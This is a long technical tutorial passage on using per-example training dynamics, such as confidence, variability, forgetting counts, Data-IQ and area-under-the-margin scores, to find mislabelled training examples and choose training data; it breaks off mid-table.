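# Using per-example training dynamics to select reliable training data

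## Why the course of training reveals something about each example

Training dynamics are the changes in a model's output on one training example over the course of training. They vary widely between examples. The probability the model gives the recorded answer may rise immediately and stay high, swing up and down, or stay near zero until late in training. Researchers use these patterns to find wrong answers in a dataset and choose which examples to train on.

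Supervised training starts from inputs paired with answers, such as photographs and the names of what they show. The answer in the dataset is the *given label*, whether or not it is right. For each input, the model computes a probability for every possible label, and the *loss* measures how poorly these probabilities fit the given label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the given label's probability. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The training algorithm usually works through the data in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's parameters a small step the other way. One pass over the whole dataset is an *epoch*, and a saved state of the model is a *checkpoint*. Running every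 example through every checkpoint and recording the probability of its given label produces the training dynamics.

Many models are first pretrained on a very large general collection of text or images, then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

Wrong given labels are called *label noise*, and they are common. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. About 18% of individual answers were wrong, and a majority vote among three workers still left 9% of the labels wrong.

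### Patterns first, exceptions later

A large network can fit randomly assigned labels. Once it has, it reproduces right and wrong labels alike, so its final state reveals little about any one example. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined the training process instead. They trained a small network for a single epoch 100 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples shrank to about what chance would produce. So an example is easy or hard because of what it has in common with the rest of the data.

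In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, and then fell. They concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and fit the noise afterwards.

That evidence is indirect, since held-out accuracy does not track the mislabelled examples themselves. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked them directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a standard image network (a ResNet-34), and followed its predictions on the wrongly labelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images. Later it switched to the wrong labels in the dataset. Liu and colleagues call these two phases early learning and memorisation.

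Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the two phases in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with uniform label noise, where each wrong label was drawn at random from the nine incorrect digits. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits predicted as their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch at which the network has memorised half the wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
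|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 83% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it reproduced more than 96% of them.

The same order appears outside image data. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the sums with wrong answers. It began to give the wrong digit it had been trained on only after step 5,000. Even then, about half of the correct digits could be read from a middle layer, so the model seems to have memorised the errors on top of the addition rule without replacing it. For fine-tuning, *Analyzing the Effect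 of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites Tänzer and colleagues, who distinguished phases of fitting, settling and memorisation in the pretrained language model BERT.

### A worked case

Take 100 nearly identical images. Ninety-five carry the label A, which is right, and five carry the label B, which is wrong. Suppose for now that the model can use only the features that all 100 images share. It must then give every image the same probability *p* of being an A, and the total loss is

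−95 ln *p* − 5 ln(1 − *p*).

With cross-entropy, each example pushes on the model's score for A by the gap between its label and the current probability. An image labelled A pushes the score up by 1 − *p*, and an image labelled B pushes it down by *p*. At the start *p* is about 0.5, so the A images push up with a total of 47.5 and the B images push down with 2.5. The probability climbs. It stops where the two sides balance:

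95(1 − *p*) = 5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.95.

At this point the 95 right labels each have a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The five wrong labels each have a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3, so they stand out even though nothing in the training marked them as wrong.

The balance does not last, because real images also have features of their own, such as a speck of dust or an odd crop. The pushes on the shared features cancel, but if only one mislabelled image has a certain speck, nothing cancels its push on that speck. That push is 0.95, nineteen times the push of a correctly labelled image. The model gradually learns to predict B when the speck is present, and the probability it gives that image's wrong label rises from 0.05 towards 1. This happens late because only one image is pushing. At the start of training, the net push on the shared features was 45, compared with 0.5 on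 a feature unique to one image, if both kinds of feature are equally strong.

At the end of training the model may give all 100 labels a probability close to 1. Only the earlier checkpoints then show the difference between the 95 and the five, which is the reason to record the whole course of training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes a related timing problem for methods that pick out clean examples after some warm-up epochs. The model has not yet fitted the correct labels if the warm-up is too short, and has begun to fit the wrong ones if it is too long.

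Liu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier on two clusters of points with randomly corrupted labels. The proof requires that the clusters be tight enough and that the data have somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples. Early in training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines its direction. As the model fits that majority, the majority's contribution shrinks while that of the wrongly labelled examples grows, and the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages for a neural network, which by the end of the first stage fits all the clean examples but not the noisy ones.

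A real network fits shared and peculiar features at the same time, so the pause at 0.05 is an idealisation, and in at least one setting the order reverses. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, computing each gradient on the full training set instead of small batches. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the right ones. This may be partly due to the task. Pairs of numbers with the same answer share no easy surface feature, so early in training there is no majority pattern for an error to violate. But that explanation does not work for MNIST, where Liu and Lu saw the same reversal, again with full-batch training. They suggest that the larger push of each noisy example is responsible. Baygorrea and Gomes, with batches of 256, found the usual order on the same digits. The general observation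 therefore seems to hold, but it may be unreliable for very large batches and for tasks whose rule takes long to find.

### When the argument fails

The worked case needs the right label to be clearly the most common among similar examples. Heavy noise shrinks its lead. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the same balance puts the right label at 0.60 and each wrong label at about 0.04. With 80% noise, the figures are 0.20 and 0.09. The true class still leads, which fits the 83% in the table, but the gap a detector can use is small. The gap disappears at 90% noise, or at 50% if there are only two classes.

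Where the errors go matters more. Suppose the same 40% of wrong labels all fall on one neighbouring class, so that four in ten images of a 3 are labelled 4 and the other six are labelled correctly. A wrong label then no longer looks very strange. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested this kind of noise, and found that a statistic of the predictions peaked within the first two epochs, whereas under uniform noise it had peaked shortly before or during memorisation.

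Human errors resemble the second kind. Wei and colleagues found that their crowd workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than most other pairs. In CIFAR-100, a set with 100 finer classes, the most common answer for some classes, such as "shrew" and "streetcar", was wrong. In such a class the model fits the wrong labels early and the correct ones late.

Errors can also form a pattern without being a majority. If an annotator calls every aeroplane over water a ship, the mislabelled images share a feature, the sea, with images of real ships. The model then learns this pattern early in training. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) report such an image in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* and measure the effect of errors learned early. They gave 20,000 CIFAR-10 images instance-dependent wrong labels, which fall on confusable images,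 and sorted these errors by how early a first model learned them. They then added each fifth separately to the same 30,000 clean images and trained new models. The earliest-learned fifth, which a rule of trusting whatever the model learns early would let through, reduced test accuracy the most.

It is less clear how common such errors are in real data. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) compared random label errors with errors from web image searches. With random errors, accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply as the network memorised them. With web errors, the drop was much smaller, and close to zero on a dataset of car models, so the paper suggests that networks may not learn patterns first on such noise. However, the drop is a rough measure of learning order. Web errors also did less harm to accuracy overall, and a network that loses little accuracy by memorising errors will show a small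 drop whether or not it learns patterns first. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) offers more direct evidence from the crowd labels on CIFAR-10. More of the human errors than of the synthetic ones were labels that a model predicts even when the example is missing from its training set. The model has learned those errors from other examples, so their training dynamics can hardly reveal them.

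The argument also fails for a correct example that is the only one of its kind. A photograph of a rare breed of dog has no similar images to reinforce what the model learns from it, so the model must fit it late and through its peculiar features, just as it fits a mislabelled image. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarises an argument by Feldman and Zhang that real datasets contain many such examples, and that a network has to memorise them to predict them correctly. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that these exceptions account for the last few percent of test accuracy and carry much of the information about under-represented groups. A low probability alone therefore does not distinguish an example that disagrees with its neighbours from one that has none.

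George and colleagues also point out that "wrong" needs a definition. If 99% of competent people would give an input one label and 1% would give it another, it is unclear whether an example with the second label is an error, so they choose a threshold. In the worked case, the five B labels could be slips or the honest judgement of five annotators about a doubtful image, and the model would settle at 0.95 either way.

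### Two uses that can conflict

Training dynamics can be used to find wrong labels and to choose informative examples to train on. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) pursued both uses in *Dataset Cartography* with one set of scores, which they plotted as a "data map". They found that when RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, gave an example's label a low probability throughout training, the label was often wrong. They also trained new models on only a third of the data. Models trained on the third with the lowest probabilities, or on the third whose probabilities fluctuated most, did better on independently collected tests than models trained on a random third.

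Someone cleaning a dataset would discard the low-probability examples, while someone looking for instructive examples would keep them. The right choice depends on how many of them are errors. WinoGrande, one of the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues used, had been carefully validated and had few low-probability examples, so keeping them carried little risk. In a dataset where 18% of the crowd labels are wrong, keeping them could fill the training set with mistakes.

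Selecting examples for their low loss also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that these examples tend to be easy, so they produce small gradients and slow learning down, and that they may not be varied enough for the model to do well on new data. In the worked case, once the model has reached 0.95, each of the 95 correct images contributes a gradient of only 0.05.

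## Recording the dynamics and computing the scores

The record of a training run is a table of given-label probabilities, with one row per training example and one column per checkpoint. *CTRL* (2022), a method for detecting wrong labels, records losses instead. A score reduces each row to one number, usually in a line or two of code. The result depends more on when the values are recorded, the number of training epochs and the number of repeated runs.

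### What to log, and when

The logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities, are the safest thing to save. The code that Swayamdipta and colleagues released for drawing data maps reads one file per epoch, containing each example's identifier, its logits and the position of the given label among them. The identifier is essential because training shuffles the data in every epoch. Full logits also show which label the model scored highest when it wasn't the given one, which helps anyone correcting the label later.

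Storage is rarely a problem. SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, has 549,368 training examples and three labels. Six epochs of its logits, at four bytes per number, take about 40 megabytes. The sums change with many classes. A million examples with 1,000 classes and 100 epochs would need 400 gigabytes. Three numbers per cell bring that down to 1.2 gigabytes: the given label's probability, its logit and the largest other logit. They are enough for every score discussed here, and for the margin score of *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), which averages the gap between the two logits. (For a language model that writes text, the given label is a whole response, and its probability needs a definition of its own.)

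The probabilities can be recorded during training or in a separate evaluation pass. The model already computes a probability for every example in a training batch, so logging it takes almost no extra computation. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) collects its probabilities this way. But the weights change during an epoch, so a column of the table doesn't describe a single model. Training also often uses random crops of the images, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Both add fluctuations that have little to do with the example. A separate pass at the end of each epoch, with random crops and dropout turned off, measures all examples with the same weights. It adds roughly a third to the computation, because calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions.

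The difference is largest in the first epoch. After one batch, a model is close to guessing, but by the end of the epoch it may have learned most of the task. With only five columns, a difference of 0.5 in the first cell moves the average by 0.1.

Papers can be vague about this choice. Swayamdipta and colleagues define their scores using the model at the end of each epoch, but also write that training supplies the necessary information without extra computation. Anyone reproducing a result should check the code.

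It is usual to record one column per epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that checkpoints every few steps would also work, as long as the first few steps, before the optimisation has settled, are skipped. The method also works for models that are not neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees, which are common for tabular data, add one small decision tree at a time, so the model after its first 10, 20 or 30 trees can serve as a checkpoint. According to the appendix to *Data-IQ* (2022), a paper on scoring tabular data, these checkpoints can be obtained even after training, because the final model contains all the earlier ones.

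### Four trajectories and their scores

Write *p*ₜ for the probability of the given label at checkpoint *t*, and *E* for the number of checkpoints. The scores are then:

- Confidence is the mean probability, μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₜ.
- Variability is the standard deviation, σ = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₜ − μ)²].
- Correctness is the fraction of checkpoints at which the model's top prediction is the given label.
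- The number of forgetting events is the number of times the prediction changes from correct to wrong between two successive checks.
- The area under the loss curve, divided by the number of checkpoints, is the mean loss, (1/*E*) Σ (−ln *p*ₜ).
- The Data-IQ score is (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ).

Take four invented examples from a task with two classes, so that a prediction is correct when *p*ₜ exceeds 0.5.

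| Example | Probability of the given label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Forgetting events | Mean loss | Data-IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fluctuating | 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Late but steady | 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
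| Probably mislabelled | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.0 | 0 (never learned) | 2.54 | 0.08 |

For the late learner, the mean is 2.65/5 = 0.53. The squared distances from it are 0.1849, 0.1089, 0.0004, 0.1024 and 0.1764. They average 0.1146, and the square root of that is 0.34. Some statistics packages divide by *E* − 1 by default, which would give 0.38. The choice of divisor does not change the ranking within a run, but it makes published values hard to compare when runs are as short as five epochs.

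Confidence separates the easy example and the probably mislabelled one from the other two, which are harder to interpret. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability *ambiguous* and describe the model as indecisive about them. But the late learner has a variability of 0.34, while the example that goes back and forth has only 0.21. Standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the values, so a steady climb from 0.10 to 0.95 counts as a wide spread. An example whose values jump from 0 to 1 halfway through training and stay there has the highest possible variability, 0.5, although the model changed its answer only once.

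An ambiguous example may therefore be one on which the model's predictions fluctuate or one that it learned late. The difference matters when choosing training data, because only the fluctuating example suggests a conflict with other examples. Correctness is 0.6 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. Such ties are common because correctness can take only six values with five checkpoints. Forgetting events do distinguish them, since the model forgets the fluctuating example once, between the second and third epochs, and never forgets the one it learned late.

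The mean loss resembles confidence but gives far more weight to very small probabilities. If one of five recorded probabilities falls from 0.01 to 0.001, confidence drops by less than 0.002, while the mean loss rises by 0.46. The late learner starts poorly, so its mean loss is clearly worse than the fluctuating example's, but its confidence is only slightly worse. *CTRL* caps the losses and smooths each curve, and reports that the exact cap and smoothing window make little difference.

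*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the accumulated loss under the name Cumulative Sample Loss. The paper uses it as a stand-in, which takes little computation, for a memorisation score. That score measures how much less often a model predicts an example correctly when the example is missing from its training data. Computing it directly means retraining the model without each example in turn. In their slides, Ravikumar and colleagues report a 10,000-fold speed-up over methods of this kind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) divides the accumulated loss by the number of epochs, as in the table, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

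### Counting forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced this count in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. For each example, their procedure stores a counter and whether the last prediction was correct, which starts at "no". Whenever the example appears in a batch, the program checks the prediction and adds one to the counter if it was correct last time and is wrong now. The program then stores the new result, and the model trains on the batch.

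Checking every example after every update would take far too much computation, so the count misses any forgetting that reverses before the example's next turn. The count is therefore a lower bound that depends on how often examples are checked. Someone who checked the fluctuating example only at epochs 2 and 4 would find it correct both times and count no forgetting.

The probably mislabelled example has no forgetting events because the model never learned it, so a simple sort would place it next to the easiest examples. Toneva and colleagues avoid this by treating examples that the model never learns as forgotten infinitely often. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) calls an example forgettable only if the model recovers it after forgetting it. If the model is right in the first epoch and wrong in the remaining nine, *SOI Matters* calls the example unlearned, whereas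 Toneva and colleagues would count one forgetting event.

The share of examples that a model never forgets varies between datasets. Over five runs, Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7% of the MNIST digits were learned and never forgotten in any run, compared with 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, they also updated a copy of the network with randomly shuffled gradients. In that copy, examples had at most two forgetting events and usually averaged fewer than one.

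When Toneva and colleagues assigned random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, every relabelled image was forgotten at least once or never learned. With the original labels, they could drop the least-forgotten 30% of the images and retrain without losing accuracy. They also removed blocks of 5,000 images at a time. Accuracy fell further when the removed images had been forgotten more often, except that the drop was smaller again for the most-forgotten images. Some of those were probably errors. The 36 most-forgotten images in CIFAR-100 all appear more than once under different labels, so no model can get every copy right. One photograph, for example, is labelled both "girl" and "baby".

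### Drawing the data map

A data map plots each example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Swayamdipta and colleagues colour the points by correctness. The points typically form a dome lying on its side, with the bulge on the right.

Arithmetic explains the shape. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. The mean of the squares is therefore at most μ. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

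σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

This rearranges to σ² + (μ − 0.5)² ≤ 0.25, so all points lie inside a half-disc of radius 0.5, centred on the left edge at a confidence of 0.5. An example with a confidence of 0.91 cannot have a variability above 0.29, and variability can reach 0.5 only if confidence is 0.5. Any table of probabilities produces points within this outline, so the dome shape is not evidence about the dataset. Datasets differ in where the points are dense.

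Easy-to-learn examples are in the top left corner, with high confidence and low variability. Most examples in SNLI and the other datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped are there. Hard-to-learn examples are in the bottom left corner, where both values are low. Ambiguous examples are on the right. Of the four worked trajectories, the easy one has (variability, confidence) coordinates of (0.11, 0.91) and the probably mislabelled one is at (0.08, 0.10). The late learner is at (0.34, 0.53), further into the ambiguous region than the fluctuating example at (0.21, 0.58).

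The regions have no natural borders. Swayamdipta and colleagues chose the thirds they trained on by rank alone, using the highest variability for ambiguous examples and the lowest confidence for hard-to-learn ones. An example can belong to both selections because the ranking by confidence ignores variability. The makeup of the hard-to-learn selection also depends on the dataset. If the model predicts 90% of the examples correctly with high confidence, the bottom left corner contains far less than a third of the data, so most of the "hard-to-learn" selection will be examples that the model gets right.

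Some papers compute confidence differently, which can reverse the meaning of the map. Swayamdipta and colleagues stress that they use the probability of the given label. Vassef and colleagues describe their confidence as the average of the model's highest predicted probability, whichever label it belongs to. For the probably mislabelled example, the highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.90, so the example would land next to the easy one, which has a confidence of 0.91. With two classes, the highest probability is never below 0.5, so the bottom half of the map would be empty. With many classes, the highest probability can be lower, which makes the problem less obvious, but an example whose label gets a very low probability can still look like one whose label gets a very high probability. Readers need to know which probability is on a data map's vertical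 axis before they can use it to draw conclusions about label errors.

### Data-IQ and the examples that stay near one half

Selecting examples for high variability misses one kind of uncertain example. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.5 at every checkpoint, it is as unsure as it can be, yet variability is zero and the point lies in the middle of the map's left edge. Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues, in *Data-IQ*, use this case to argue for their own score, the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* stays at 0.5.

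The new score is closely related to the old ones. Expanding the product gives the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*². The mean of *p* is μ, and the mean of *p*² is σ² + μ². Hence

mean of *p*(1 − *p*) = μ(1 − μ) − σ².

For the late learner, this is 0.53 × 0.47 − 0.1146 = 0.1345, as in the table. The score adds no information beyond confidence and variability, but at equal confidence, the example with less variability gets the higher Data-IQ score. This is why the fluctuating example, at 0.20, now ranks above the late learner, at 0.13.

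The scores also have a statistical interpretation. If we pick a checkpoint at random and draw a label from its probabilities, whether that label matches the given one has variance μ(1 − μ). One part of this variance, σ², comes from differences between checkpoints, and the rest comes from each checkpoint's own uncertainty. Seedat and colleagues call the first part model uncertainty and the second part uncertainty inherent in the data. The second name is too strong for a short run, because much of the late learner's score comes from the two epochs in which its probability was passing through 0.55 and 0.85, and might vanish with more training.

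Seedat and colleagues consider only examples whose Data-IQ score is below the dataset's median to be easy or hard. Such an example is easy if its confidence is at least 0.75 and hard if its confidence is at most 0.25. All other examples are ambiguous. The rule classifies the four trajectories as expected, with both middle examples ambiguous. But no more than half of the examples can score below the median, so at least half of every dataset counts as ambiguous, however clean it is. When the paper compares datasets by their share of easy examples, it reports shares of up to 70%, so it must have used another cut-off there.

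The main argument for Data-IQ is its stability across models. On four medical datasets, *Data-IQ* compares a neural network with three kinds of boosted trees that reached similar accuracy. The rank correlation between the models' scores averaged 0.72 to 0.85 for Data-IQ, depending on the dataset, and 0.44 to 0.53 for variability. The advantage was smaller between neural networks that differed in size and dropout, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 for Data-IQ and 0.66 to 0.96 for variability. The identity above suggests one reason for this stability. When variability is small, the Data-IQ score is almost μ(1 − μ), so it may be stable simply because confidence is.

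### How many epochs

Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned for five or six epochs and found that variability from shorter runs correlated well with variability from the full run. Toneva and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for 200 epochs. Their ranking of examples by forgetting events was usable after 25 epochs and very stable after 75.

A longer run can make the scores less useful, because all these averages depend on how much of the run comes after the model has fitted the data. Suppose training on the four examples continues for another 15 epochs and the late learner stays at 0.95. Its confidence rises from 0.53 to 0.85, although its early epochs are unchanged. Suppose also that the model memorises the wrong label and gives it 0.99 in all 15 epochs. The mislabelled example's confidence then rises from 0.10 to 0.77 and its variability from 0.08 to 0.39, which moves it from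 the hard-to-learn corner of the data map to the ambiguous region. Its Data-IQ score falls to 0.03, so the rule of Seedat and colleagues could classify it as easy.

A milder version of this drift occurs in practice. *Learning from Training Dynamics* found that mislabelled examples had a lower mean probability than clean ones but a higher variance, especially in the second half of training. Looking for errors only among examples with both low confidence and low variability would therefore miss mislabelled examples that the model has begun to memorise.

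Very short runs distort the map in another way. *Data-IQ* tracks an easy, a hard and an ambiguous example from tabular data through one training run. Early stopping, which ends training when held-out performance stops improving, would have ended this run after about ten epochs. Up to that point, the easy and hard examples had higher variability than the ambiguous one, because their probabilities were still moving towards 1 and 0 while the ambiguous example's stayed near the middle. The data map took on its familiar shape only after another ten to twenty epochs, during which the model overfit.

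No epoch count suits every task. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) argues for summing a score over the whole run, since single epochs fluctuate and nobody knows in advance which ones are the most informative. But the sum still depends on the length of the run, and scores from runs of different lengths are not comparable. With a complete log, it takes little compute to score the examples from the first half of the columns, then from all of them, and see which ones change rank. Under random label noise, the early peak in held-out accuracy also helps in choosing the window.

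### How many runs

Runs with different random seeds start from different weights, at least in the new output layer, and see the data in a different order. On WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning dataset, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained with five seeds and found average correlations of 0.75 or more between runs, for both confidence and variability. They call this fairly stable, and it is stable enough to describe the whole dataset, but it is less reliable for decisions about individual examples. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two runs with a correlation of 0.75 would agree on about 69% of the top third, compared with 33% by chance.

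Averaging over several runs helps, by an amount that a standard formula from psychological testing predicts. If single runs correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* runs should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Toneva and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 match the formula. Their forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.892 between single runs. For sums over five runs, the formula predicts 0.976, which is what they measured. On WinoGrande, where the correlation between single runs is 0.75, averaging three runs should raise it to 0.90. Five runs should raise it to 0.94, and agreement on the top third would rise to about 85%. A single run is probably enough to draw a map and look at its corners, but deciding which examples to delete or keep requires three to five.

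Variability should be computed for each run separately and then averaged across runs. Pooling the probabilities of all runs would add the differences between runs to the differences between checkpoints. If one run learned an example in the first epoch and another never learned it, the example's probability would then seem to have fluctuated during training. Confidence is the same either way when the runs have equal length.

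The scores depend on the model, even when more seeds are used. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that different pretrained models produce maps that look similar overall, but the same example can fall in different regions. The regions were also less distinct with weaker models, such as one that only counts words.

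## Finding mislabelled examples and setting the cut-off

The scores rank examples from most to least suspicious, but they do not show where the errors end. If some labels have been verified, the obvious method is to filter the training set at several cut-offs, train a model on each remainder, and keep the cut-off whose model does best on the verified examples. George and colleagues tried this on text and tabular datasets labelled by imperfect automatic rules, and it usually beat training on everything. When the validation labels were as noisy as the training labels, the best-scoring option was mostly to remove nothing. A model that has learned the labelling rules' mistakes scores well on such a validation set by repeating them, so filtering looks harmful. A noisy validation set can still help to tune the classifier that produces the training dynamics, as in *Benchmarking noisy label detection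 methods* (2025).

Verified labels are expensive, and George and colleagues point out that they might be more useful as training data. The alternative is to add examples of a known type to the training set and see how they score.

### Planting known errors

Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training examples, about 400 of 40,000. They chose examples from the easy-to-learn region, where the original labels were almost certainly right, so that flipping them would produce real errors. They then retrained RoBERTa and recomputed the scores. The flipped examples now had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability.

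To get a cut-off, they fitted a linear classifier to equal numbers of flipped and unflipped examples, with confidence as its only input, which makes the classifier a simple threshold on confidence. On a similar balanced test set, it reached an F1 score of 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged). With variability as the only input, F1 was 70%, barely better than the 67% that comes from flagging every example in a balanced set.

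They then applied the confidence classifier to the original training run, without planted errors, and did the same for SNLI. Two of the researchers re-annotated a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels or the classifier's verdicts.

| Dataset | Flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
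| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

(The paper describes samples of 50 from each group, which cannot be right for the flagged WinoGrande examples, as there were only 31.)

The flagged examples are clearly more often wrong or ambiguous than the rest, but the cut-off misses many such examples. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are wrong or ambiguous, the cut-off missed about 5,200 and found 21. For SNLI, the same calculation gives roughly 19,000 missed and 11,000 found. Samples of 50 are too small to take these figures literally, since 4% is two examples, and many of the missed ones may be ambiguous rather than wrong. Still, the method did not match its perfect score on planted errors when applied to real ones.

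The choice of planted errors probably explains much of this. A clear example with its label reversed is the easiest kind of error to find, whereas people tend to mislabel confusing examples. The planted errors should therefore include some on harder examples and, in a task with many classes, use labels that an annotator might plausibly have chosen.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also retrained on WinoGrande without the flagged examples. Accuracy changed little, which is unsurprising because they had removed fewer than one example in a thousand.

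### Adding a class that does not exist

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, plant errors that cannot turn out to be correct by accident. Their score starts from the margin, the logit of the given label *y* minus the largest other logit:

*M*ₜ = *z*ₜ(*y*) − max over *i* ≠ *y* of *z*ₜ(*i*).

The area under the margin (AUM) is the mean of the margin *M*ₜ over the epochs. Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", and its margins over five epochs are −3, −4, −3, −1 and +1. The network predicts "dog" by the last epoch, but the AUM is −2. Averaging also makes the ranking more stable. AUM rankings from networks of different depth and design had a correlation above 98%, compared with roughly 75% for margins from a single epoch.

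Zero may look like a natural cut-off. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, most images with a negative AUM are indeed mislabelled. But on CIFAR-100 with the same share of errors, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images have a negative AUM as well. Pleiss and colleagues therefore find the cut-off for each dataset with what they call threshold samples:

1. From *N* training examples in *c* classes, pick *N*/(*c* + 1) at random. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is 4,091.
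2. Change their labels to a new, meaningless class and add an output for it to the network.
3. Train on the whole set, but stop before the first scheduled drop in the learning rate. Compute every example's AUM.
4. Take the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs as the cut-off.
5. Flag all other examples whose AUM is at or below it.
6. Repeat with different threshold samples, to score the examples that served as threshold samples in the first run.

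The images in the fake class have nothing in common, so the network can learn their label only by memorising them one at a time, as it would with mislabelled examples. Assigning random labels from the existing classes instead would sometimes correct an example that was already mislabelled. Assigning *N*/(*c* + 1) examples to the fake class makes it about as common as a real one. Stopping training early limits memorisation, and Pleiss and colleagues also cut the batch size from 256 to 64 on the smaller datasets for the same reason. The two shortened runs together take about as much computation as one normal training run.

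On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained only on the correctly labelled images reached 9.7%. The comparison flatters the method somewhat, because the network with 43.3% error trained to the end without early stopping and had time to memorise the wrong labels. The gains on datasets without added errors were much smaller:

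| Dataset | Share removed | Test error, all data | Test error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 (web image searches) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K (web image searches) | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The WebVision50, Clothing100K and ImageNet figures come from single runs, so the small increase on ImageNet may be chance. On CIFAR-100, removing images at random always raised the error, while removing them in order of AUM gave the lowest error with the cut-off almost exactly at the 99th percentile. The error isn't very sensitive to the choice of percentile. With 40% errors added to CIFAR-100, using the 90th percentile instead of the 99th raised the test error from 39% to 41%.

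The method has trouble when the errors are systematic. The idealised model used earlier, in which the network sees only the features that similar images share, shows why. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Take CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, and let the fake class hold one eleventh of the images. The margins are then:

| Example | Errors spread evenly over nine classes | Errors all in one neighbouring class |
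|---|---|---|
| Correct label | ln(0.60/0.044) = 2.6 | ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.4 |
| Wrong label | ln(0.044/0.60) = −2.6 | ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.4 |
| Threshold sample | ln(1/6) = −1.8 | ln(1/6) = −1.8 |

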